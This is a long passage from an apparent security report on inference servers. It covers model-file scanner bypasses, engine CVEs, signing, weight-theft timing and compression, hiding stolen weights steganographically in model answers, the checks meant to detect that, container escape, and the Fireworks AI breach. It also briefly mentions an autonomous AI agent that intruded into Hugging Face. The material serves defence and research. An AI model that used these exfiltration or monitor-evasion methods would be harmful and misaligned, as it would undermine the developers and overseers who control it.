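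Jinja's developers warn that even in the sandbox, a small template can produce a huge amount of text and use up the server's processor time or memory. They advise limiting both and giving the template only the data it needs. If an engine passes a powerful object to the template, the template can call that object's ordinary methods, which may undo much of the sandbox's protection.

### What data-only weight formats remove

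Older PyTorch weight files use pickle, so loading one can run the publisher's code. Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then the header in JSON, then the weights. The format has no place for executable code, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading a file can't run arbitrary code. The header can't exceed 100 megabytes, so an attacker can't exhaust the server's memory with an enormous one.

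Hugging Face's *safetensors* describes a header that gives each tensor's type, dimensions, and the positions where its data starts and ends. The end position gives the program reading the file a check that GGUF lacks. In the invented example, 1,000 two-byte values need 2,000 bytes, so the program can reject the file if the start and end positions are only 200 bytes apart. An attacker could instead write positions 2,000 bytes apart even if the file is shorter than that, so the program also has to compare the positions with the file's real length.

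The safetensors library originally checked whether tensors followed one another without gaps, but not whether their positions matched the total size of the data. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits found this flaw during a week-long review in March 2023, described in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023). They also found that the size calculation could overflow.

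Ollama's developers made much the same omission three years later, with far worse results. The safetensors library is written in Rust, which, like Go, checks array positions, and its core had no code that bypassed those checks. A false size could therefore crash a program but was unlikely to leak its memory. The auditors were more concerned that someone could make a file valid in two formats by adding data after the last tensor, so that two programs could load different models from it. The format now requires tensors to account for all the data, which prevents this in programs that enforce the rule.

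The safetensors audit had ten findings, none of them high severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* (2023) reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, while acknowledging that no audit can prove a program has no flaws. EleutherAI, a research group that helped arrange the audit, had an interest in a good result, but the full report is public. The library is also small, around 400 lines by Hugging Face's count, so other people can check it fairly easily.

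The auditors found a way to run code in the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The tool has to open the PyTorch file before it can write the new one, so it is exposed to the attack that safetensors prevents. Operators should convert untrusted files on an isolated machine, or download a version that is already in safetensors.

### What remains

A data-only format protects a server only if the server rejects older formats. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC described another SGLang flaw, CVE-2026-15976, in a function that replaces a running model's weights with new ones from disk. The function could fall back to unrestricted unpickling when it loaded weights in the older .bin format. An operator who used only safetensors files could still be vulnerable if an attacker could call this function and point it to a different model. SGLang's maintainers had not yet released a patch. CERT/CC advises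 operators to disable endpoints they don't use and keep the rest away from untrusted networks.

Safetensors also covers only the weights, and the model folder still contains a template, tokenizer data and perhaps Python code. CERT/CC describes the reranking attack with a GGUF file, but the flaw was in how SGLang ran the template, so moving the weights to safetensors would probably not have prevented it. The format doesn't check the weights' values either, so a publisher can train a model to behave badly and save it in a valid file.

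Python code in the folder is the largest remaining risk, because it is meant to be run and no sandbox restricts it by default. An operator who needs such a model can read the code first, then pin the download to that version so that the publisher's later changes don't reach the server. The chat template is worth reading too, since even a long one has only a few hundred lines. An unfamiliar model is safest to run first on a machine with no credentials or outgoing connections. It is also safest to test every feature that the real server will offer during that run, because the SGLang template, for example, would have done nothing until the first reranking request.

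## How scanners, safe modes and patches are bypassed

Few operators read model files themselves. They rely on a scanner, a restricted loading mode, a setting or a patch to keep harmful content out, and researchers have found ways past all of these. These defenses fail for similar reasons, because the check examined something other than what the program later used. Two programs may read the same file differently, or one part of a program may skip a check that the rest performs.

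### Scanners that read a file differently from the loader

A pickle scanner checks a model file without loading it. It finds the pickle inside, reads the instructions and compares the functions they would import with a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of dangerous functions, and Fickling uses an allowlist of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines the two.

This works only if the scanner reads the file exactly as the loading program will. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes two flaws that made PickleScan read files differently from PyTorch. In CVE-2025-10155, the scanner used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents. If an attacker gave an ordinary pickle one of PyTorch's extensions, the scanner tried the wrong format and stopped with an error, but PyTorch loaded the file. In CVE-2025-10156, a wrong checksum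 in a ZIP archive stopped the scanner, but PyTorch, which is built without that checksum test, loaded the archive. PickleScan's maintainer fixed both flaws in version 0.0.31, about two months after JFrog reported them.

Python's own tools also interpret some pickles differently. Python includes two programs that unpickle data and a third, pickletools, that only lists a pickle's instructions. Public scanners rely on pickletools, according to *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026). The researchers ran randomly generated pickles through all three programs and compared the results. They found 14 discrepancies, each within ten minutes of starting a run, and an attacker could use four of them to get past a scanner. In one, both unpicklers accepted base-16 numbers, while pickletools accepted only base 10 and stopped with an error. The researchers used this to build a file that ran system commands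 without raising an alert in PickleScan's summary. Python's developers had fixed three of the four exploitable discrepancies by the time the paper appeared.

The loading program may also accept formats that the scanner's developers didn't consider. PyTorch no longer saves models as TAR archives, for example, but it still loads them. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 22 ways to pack a pickle so that one of five common machine-learning libraries would load it. They put an obvious system command in each, to make detection as easy as possible. Four leading scanners all missed 19 of the 22. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner or its ZIP library fail with an error, seven of which worked against all four scanners.

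A scanner that reads the file correctly can still miss dangerous functions because its list of them is incomplete. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions in Python and three popular libraries that an attacker could misuse, and 89 percent of them got past the best of the four scanners. *PickleBall* (2025) shows that an attacker can also import a forbidden function through a permitted module that contains it.

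### How often scanners are wrong

Those figures count possible attacks, and real attackers may use cruder ones. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of ordinary performance by testing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, mostly real models from Hugging Face and earlier studies. DITTO is also the name of their own scanner.

| Scanner | Files it could read | False alarms on harmless files | Malicious files missed |
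|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that the scanner couldn't read, which makes the older scanners look better than they were. ModelScan marked seven malicious files as safe and failed to read nine others, so it caught 76 of the 92 malicious files. PickleScan's perfect score leaves out at least seven malicious files, all built with the packing methods that Liu and colleagues had published.

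False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. If 10 files in 10,000 were malicious, a scanner with PickleScan's false-alarm rate would flag about 2,870 harmless files along with those 10, and few people would check them all. The same function can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, so a list of function names can't separate the two. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 of the recent, popular pickle files in the study that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a flagged function for an ordinary purpose.

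DITTO avoids the mismatch by letting the real library open the file. It intercepts the pickle just before the library unpacks it, then works through the instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. A language model judges from the result whether the file would do anything besides rebuild a model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with about a fifth of a second for the other scanners.

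DITTO's design addresses the cause of the problem, but its scores need independent confirmation because its developers assembled the test set and included two attacks of their own. Its accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also add text to a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but one such test is weak evidence.

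### A web address with two meanings

vLLM's image downloader had the same problem with web addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) describes the original flaw, an SSRF: vLLM fetched pictures and videos from addresses supplied by clients without adequate limits on where they led. Checking the host name against a list of permitted sites should have solved this.

In January 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a way around the check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026), vLLM used one Python library to find the host name for the check and another to make the request. The libraries followed different standards for web addresses and interpreted backslashes differently. A client could therefore send an address that passed the check as a permitted site but made vLLM contact a machine on the internal network. In llm-d, a system for running vLLM across many containers, a client could use this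 to send false information about the KV cache to a management service, which could destabilize the whole system.

Version 0.14.1 fixed this flaw for only one of vLLM's two download functions. The repaired check read addresses the same way as the library behind the synchronous function, but the asynchronous function used a third library that read backslashes differently. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) describes the resulting bypass, CVE-2026-25960, and lists 0.17.0 as the fixed version. The bypass scores 5.4 and the January flaw 7.1, mainly because the scorers rated the effect on confidentiality as low for the bypass and high for the January flaw. Both flaws let a client choose where the server connects, so operators have little reason to treat the later one as minor.

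A more durable repair would be to parse the URL once and pass the resulting host name to the function that makes the connection. Redirects need separate handling, because a permitted site can redirect the request to another address after the check. Firewall rules on outgoing connections avoid the parsing disagreement because they apply to the connection the server actually makes.

### A hole in PyTorch's safe mode

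Setting `weights_only` to true makes PyTorch load pickles in a restricted mode, which refuses any function or class that isn't on a short allowlist. PyTorch's security documentation described this mode as safe, and many developers adopted it for that reason.

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a model file run commands even in PyTorch's recommended safe loading mode. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery. The flaw affects version 2.5.1 and earlier, has a severity score of 9.3, and was fixed in 2.6.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). Someone who saw the recommended setting in a program's code could reasonably have concluded that loading was safe, but safety depended just as much on the installed version of PyTorch.

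Version 2.6.0 also made the restricted mode the default. This protects developers who never thought about the setting, but some programs turn it off because their models need functions outside the allowlist. Liu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's NeMo, a toolkit for building AI models, does so explicitly. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites an earlier test in which the mode rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face, or about 15 percent, and operators who see such errors may turn the mode off.

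Pradhan and colleagues also report getting past the restricted mode with 961 of 1,000 malicious files. Their attack replaces a class on the allowlist with a harmful version of the same name. PyTorch checks the name against the list and runs the attacker's code. But the victim must first install the attacker's Python package, and a hostile package can generally run code without a model file. The attack is therefore better evidence against installing whatever packages a model's page recommends than against the restricted mode. Such instructions are uncommon. The researchers found 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

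The restricted mode also controls only which functions a file can call, so it didn't prevent the prompt-embeddings flaw in vLLM (CVE-2025-62164).

### A refusal overridden in two files

Leaving trust_remote_code off is meant to prevent a model's own Python code from running, but in vLLM versions from 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0, this setting didn't always work. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) traces CVE-2026-27893 to two files, one for NVIDIA's Nemotron vision-language models and one for Kimi K2.5. Both loaded part of the model through Hugging Face's library with trust_remote_code turned on, whatever the operator had chosen.

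An attacker could publish a model that uses one of these files and includes harmful Python code. That code could run with all of vLLM's privileges even if an operator loaded the model with remote code turned off. The severity score is 8.8. As of 27 March, the day the advisory appeared, CISA knew of no attacks, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026).

vLLM's developers had already repaired this protection twice. CVE-2025-66448 concerned the code that reads a model's configuration, and CVE-2026-22807 covered a broader problem at start-up. Both repairs were in place and working, but the two model files loaded their components by a different route. Engines support many model architectures, often with a separate file for each, so one contributor's shortcut can undo a setting that the rest of the program respects.

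The advisory's fix is to pass on the operator's choice in both files and stop with a clear error if the model needs remote code that the operator hasn't allowed. An automated test for hard-coded permission would help prevent the same mistake in future model files. Operators can't easily verify such a setting, so the earlier advice to try unfamiliar models on an isolated machine applies even with remote code turned off.

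### A patch that missed a calculation

A patch can also cover only part of a flaw. CVE-2026-27940 is in llama.cpp's function for reading GGUF files. The function calculates how much memory it needs, reserves that amount and copies data from the file into it. If numbers in the file are large enough, the calculation overflows and the function reserves too little. With the earlier counter that stops at 255, a program that needs 260 bytes would reserve only 4 and then overwrite the next 256.

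llama.cpp's developers had already fixed a similar overflow in the same file, CVE-2025-53630, but the fix "overlooked some areas", according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026). The calculation of the total memory size was still unprotected, as the advisory's title in CVELogic's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) indicates. A crafted file could write at least 528 bytes past the end of the buffer. The attacker chooses those bytes, which makes this more dangerous than a simple crash. Build b8146 fixes the flaw, which scores 7.8.

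People who install llama.cpp through their operating system may not get the fix promptly. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) lists the package in Ubuntu 26.04 as still needing evaluation and 25.10 as no longer supported. Operators should check the build number as well as checking for updates.

It is hard to know whether other calculations in the file have the same problem. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran more than 12 million automated tests on llama.cpp's GGUF reader over 24 hours and saw no crashes. This is mildly reassuring, but random testing can easily miss the unusual combination of very large numbers that an overflow may need, and the researchers limit their result to the code their tests reached.

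SGLang's pickle flaws also recurred after narrow repairs. After fixing a reported line of code, developers need to search for all other code that relies on the same assumption. In llama.cpp, this would mean checking every size calculated from numbers in a file.

### Whether to scan pickles or ban them

Scanners cost little to run and need no cooperation from publishers. They also catch most known attacks. In the test by Qin and colleagues, even ModelScan, which missed the most, detected over 80% of malicious files. A site such as Hugging Face has few alternatives to scanning, because it hosts millions of models and banning pickle would make many of them unavailable.

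Some software still needs pickle. When Liu and colleagues reported two unsafe loading methods in NeMo, NVIDIA removed one and postponed a decision on the other for a year. It acknowledged the problem but said it couldn't fix it "without rendering the application unusable".

A company that serves only a few models can choose ones that don't use pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929, or 9.3 percent, so banning pickle would leave most recent, popular models available. The 929 include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format.

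JFrog recommends allowing only safe formats and removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. JFrog sells scanning products, so its advice to restrict pickle goes somewhat against its own interest. Rejecting every file that causes an error would have stopped both file-reading attacks on PickleScan. PickleScan failed to read only 18 of the 1,051 test files, so the rule would cause fairly little disruption there. With ModelScan, it would have rejected 218 files, nearly all of them harmless.

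For most operators, the best policy is probably to ban pickle by default and use scanners for the exceptions, because a scanner has to recognise each variation of an attack that a ban rules out entirely. These measures aren't enough on their own, since the llama.cpp and vLLM flaws don't depend on pickle.

### What a signature on a model proves

A digital signature lets an operator check where a model came from. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The operator recomputes the hashes and uses the publisher's public key to check that they match the signed list. Changing any signed file changes its hash, so the check fails. *Sentry* (2025) describes the purpose as verifying that nobody has tampered with the files on their way to the user.

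The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. OpenSSF says the tool works with models of any format and size and accepts several kinds of key. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue this way and says developers can then confirm that they are "authentic and unmodified".

A valid signature proves that someone with a certain private key signed exactly these files. The operator still has to know whose key it is, since anyone can create a key and give it a famous company's name. The signature doesn't show that the model is harmless, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model and an honest one can unknowingly sign a flawed one. Someone who steals a publisher's key can also produce valid signatures. Google (2023) acknowledges that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model and recommends adding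 a signed record of how it was built. That record could reveal that the model came from an unexpected source, but it can't rule out bad behaviour.

Signatures, like scanners, can fail if they cover something other than what the server uses. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. An attacker can then change the chat template without invalidating the weights' signature. Developers can prevent this attack by also signing the template, code and settings, and having the server check them all when it runs the model.

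Quantizing a model changes its files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". An operator who downloads a volunteer's quantized version can check only the volunteer's signature, if there is one. To get the original publisher's assurance, the operator can download the signed original, verify it and quantize it themselves.

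A signature also does nothing unless someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures is still a manual step when servers download models. The closest existing tool, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, adds a small program to each selected Kubernetes deployment to verify the model before the server starts. This check covers only the files at that moment, and proving what a running server has loaded requires attestation.

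## Stealing the weights from a compromised server

An attacker who gets past these defenses and takes control of a model server may try to copy the model's weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A thief can also remove the safeguards trained into the weights and share the altered model. Many servers run models that anyone can download, so theft mainly concerns companies with private models or private versions of public ones.

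### Where the weights are

An operator can encrypt a model's weights on disk and in transit, but the server has to decrypt them before the GPU can do the arithmetic that answers a prompt. Computing directly on encrypted numbers is possible, but far too slow for a large language model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable models, therefore calls for tamper protection around the GPU's computing cores and memory.

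The weights of a running model usually exist in several places:

| Place | When the weights are there | What an intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model store, such as cloud storage | All the time | A credential that can read the store |
| The server's disk | From the download until someone deletes the files | Permission to read the files |
| Main memory | During loading, and longer if the engine keeps some weights there to save GPU memory | Control of the engine's process, or administrator rights |
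| GPU memory | While the model is running | Control of a GPU worker, or administrator rights |

Weights are easiest to steal as files, because the files are already in a format that other engines can load, and the settings and tokenizer are usually in the same folder. Encrypting the disk protects the weights if someone removes the drive, but it does little against an intruder on the running server, because the operating system decrypts the files for any program that has permission to read them.

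Copying weights from GPU memory takes more work. An intruder who controls a worker process can move the weights back to main memory with the same library functions the engine uses. But engines often merge or rearrange weights to speed up inference, and the intruder may have to undo those changes before the copy works elsewhere.

### What code execution gives an intruder

An intruder who takes over the engine can normally read the model files, because the engine loads them at start-up. The Triton chain and the pickle flaws could therefore let an attacker steal the weights. An intruder who compromises a gateway may be unable to reach the weights, because the gateway doesn't hold them.

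Operators can make it harder for an intruder who can run code in the engine to steal the weights. For example, a separate program can decrypt and load the weight files, so that the engine's own account can't read them. The intruder would then have to extract the weights from memory.

Splitting a model over several machines can also limit what an attacker steals from one of them. If a model with 405 billion weights runs on two machines, each machine's GPUs hold only about half of the weights, which can't produce sensible answers on their own. But this protects the weights only if neither machine can read the other half. Operators often give every machine all the weight files, or a credential for the storage that holds them, and let each GPU worker load its own part.

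A stolen storage credential is especially useful to an attacker because it lets them download the weights to another machine, where limits on the model server's outgoing traffic don't apply. An operator who relies on such limits should also allow only approved machines to access the storage and monitor its access logs.

### How long a transfer takes

The weights are far larger than most things intruders steal, so sending them out takes time. The number of seconds is

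t = P × b / r

where P is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight and r is the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model of one trillion weights at one byte (8 bits) each is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
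|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 1 trillion weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 70 billion weights, 8 bits each | 70 GB | 9 minutes | 16 hours | 6.5 days |
| 8 billion weights, 8 bits each | 8 GB | 1 minute | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |

These times leave out network overhead and interruptions. Connections in data centres can be much faster than any assumed here, and at 100 gigabits per second, copying the trillion-weight model would take 80 seconds. Without a limit on outgoing traffic, people would have little chance of stopping the transfer once it started.

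File size matters most for companies that adapt a public model to their own data, because many of them train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. A thief can download the public model and needs to steal only the adapter. An adapter with 100 million weights at two bytes each is 200 megabytes, which takes under half an hour to transfer even at 1 megabit per second.

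A thief can also compress the weights before copying them off the server. Inference engines already store weights in fewer bits, but they have to keep the model fast enough to use. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later by training the model a little more. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They sorted groups of weights into clusters and stored only which cluster each group belonged to, then did the same with the remaining errors. This reduced 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a fourteenth of the original size (they round this to 16-fold compression).

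They then trained the restored model on one billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what its developers had used. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same training, so the restored model's accuracy came from the stolen weights.

The results for larger models are less certain. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent at 1.52 bits per weight, although Brown and colleagues trained it only a twentieth as much. They also suggest that Llama 3 70B could shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how close the compressed weights were to the originals, not how well the model answered. Many operators already serve models at 8 or 4 bits per weight, so a thief would gain less by compressing them further. Going from 8 bits to 1.15 would cut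 the 93 days in the example to about 13, if a trillion-weight model tolerated the compression as well as the small one did.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues for a traffic limit because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network. The limit works whatever flaw the attacker used, even an unknown one, as long as the attacker can't switch the limit off. It therefore belongs on separate network equipment, not on the model server.

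The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers that hold the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. With the trillion-weight model, each server would send only 100 megabytes. At 1 megabit per second per server, the whole theft would take about 13 minutes, instead of 93 days through a single server.

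A public service also has to send answers to its users, so its limit can't be lower than their normal traffic. An intruder can hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for example through small choices of wording, and collect them with ordinary customer accounts. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

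where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, 200,000 attacker accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. With their figures for E, the formula gives these times:

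| What each user receives per day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

The type of output matters even more than compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only text, and producing images and audio on other machines. The language model's link can then be slow, even if the service as a whole sends users a lot of data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* adds that text compresses better than weights, so an operator could compress the answers and lower the link's limit further.

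The times in the table are closer to a worst case than a forecast. They are based on an attacker who can run 200,000 accounts, and 32-fold compression goes beyond what Brown and colleagues tested on MMLU. Their estimate of the attacker's chance of success depends heavily on another guess, that defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the attack each day. At that rate, the attacker would complete the 188-day theft 83 percent of the time, but the 6,000-day theft only 0.25 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sending more data may make detection more likely, but their calculation ignores this.

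Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers for hidden data. An engine picks tokens using random numbers that it generates from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted machine can repeat the calculation with the same seed and compare the tokens. Small numerical differences between GPUs cause some mismatches even in answers that nobody has tampered with, and a careful attacker can hide data among them. In their tests on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model from a server that sends 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

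This check can still miss slow leaks. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a later version of the method failed to detect, within 250 responses, some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the trillion-weight model in the first example would take about 270 trillion tokens, which is hardly practical, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. The check can therefore protect a large model much better than it protects the server's passwords and keys.

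Thiergart and colleagues recommend a stricter setup for models a company uses only internally. Machines with access to the weights would be on an isolated network in one building, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave it. Anything too large for that link would be carried out on encrypted drives. The limit on transfer speed only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, so it wouldn't protect a small adapter.

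Brown and colleagues also tested two changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. The second change, a hidden watermark that records the time and the server, worked better. It survived further training and took a tenth of a second to make on one GPU. The watermark could help a company prove where a stolen copy came from, but it doesn't prevent theft. The researchers didn't test it against a thief who was trying to remove it.

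### Escaping from a container on shared hardware

An attacker who rents space on the same machine as the victim may not need a flaw in the victim's engine. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, which have separate files and processes but share the host's operating system. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives these containers access to the GPUs.

In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in this toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files the container starts from. An attacker could build an image whose settings made the helper load the attacker's code, which would give them control of the host.

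From there, the attacker could read the model files and memory of every other container on the machine. Updating or hardening the victim's engine wouldn't prevent this. The attacker had to get their own image running on the shared host, so a customer who could only send chat requests couldn't exploit the flaw. Services that run images from many customers side by side were most at risk. An operator that runs no customer images could still be attacked through an image it downloaded from an untrustworthy publisher.

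The flaw affects the toolkit up to version 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, is fixed in version 25.3.1. Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers. A virtual machine gives each customer a separate operating system, so an attacker who escaped from a container would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach other customers. Hardware enclaves are meant to protect the weights even from an attacker who controls the host.

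### The Fireworks AI breach

The leak of Notion chats was part of a larger breach at Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers. In autumn 2026, Fireworks became one of the few companies to report that intruders had reached customers' model weights. It described two intrusions, neither of which began with a known flaw in an inference engine.

Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read settings for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*, citing the company's notices). The settings included API keys and other secrets that customers had stored there. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

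The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). The next day, they used that access to reach the development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said this breach involved tens of thousands of files.

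On 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks disclosed that the breach was more serious than first reported. It said the intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights". Claims Journal links the weights to the first intrusion.

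Fireworks hasn't publicly explained what "incomplete" means. The intruders may have copied only some of a model's files, or the weights may have come from models that were still in training. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, uses a word that means "unfinished", but that may only be the reporter's translation. The difference matters to the customers because a few files from a finished model could be useless on their own, while a full set of weights saved late in training could work almost as well as the final model.

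It is also unknown how the attackers first obtained the internal credentials. No public evidence points to an engine flaw, though one could in principle have exposed them. Fireworks attributes the activity to an LLMjacking group, which may have come across the weights while looking for keys.

Several customers have described their own losses:

- **Uber** had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks. An attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there on 7 October, and Uber's alerts never went off.
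- **Cursor**, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agent's work. The records contained passwords or keys that someone used to tamper with an extension for Claude Code. Cursor's marketplace cache served the altered extension for about 11 hours on 29 October.
- **Notion**'s leaked chats came from less than 1 percent of its workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). For most of those workspaces, the transcripts weren't labelled with the writer or the workspace.

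David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses. But the cases show how a hosting company's credentials can expose systems far outside its own servers.

杨 reports that Fireworks has revoked credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and tightened network access. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for training and batch jobs. It had seen no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October, and it had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service. Narrower credentials and a stronger separation between development machines and customer data might have prevented the reported steps, but patching an engine would have prevented none of them.

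### Security levels and what laboratories promise

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that gave the field its usual scale for this kind of protection. Rinberg and colleagues summarise the five levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

1. Security Level 1 (SL1) probably stops amateurs.
2. SL2 probably stops most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
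3. SL3 probably stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. SL4 probably stops most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies.
5. SL5 could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out what SL5 would require. It assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force behind it wants leading laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that doesn't mean either company meets the standard.

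Laboratories' public promises are less demanding and vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some laboratories commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites the company when discussing this defense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises strong controls based on RAND's advice, but only "if and when" its models prove capable of certain dangerous tasks. The reviewers gave the developer no credit for measurable security targets because it had set none. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether a laboratory has reached the security level it names.

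### How many thefts are public

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of someone stealing a model's weights through a flaw in an inference engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft by any route as of December 2025. The closest case since then is the Fireworks breach, where the attackers reportedly got in through credentials and a supplier. Earlier leaks came from people who had legitimate access. Meta's first Llama model, for example, spread online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers.

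Attackers do break into AI companies, sometimes through flaws in inference engines, as happened at NEAR AI. But they often seem to want something other than the model weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials. Criminals can sell a stolen key at once, whereas someone who steals a very large model has to pay for the hardware to run it.

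The lack of public cases is fairly good evidence that stolen private models aren't circulating widely, because users would probably recognise a leading model if someone offered it openly. It is much weaker evidence against secret theft, because a government or competitor could study a stolen model without releasing it, and the victim might not notice the copying. Even a victim who noticed might have no legal duty to tell the public, because breach-notification laws generally cover personal information, such as the driver's licence data in the Uber breach, rather than model weights.

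## Copying a model through its ordinary API

A customer can copy part of a model, or train an imitation of it, by sending ordinary requests and keeping the answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between fidelity and accuracy. A copy with high fidelity behaves like the original on every input, so an attacker who wants one tries to recover the weights. A copy with high accuracy only has to do as well as the original at some task, such as writing code. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, aims at accuracy.

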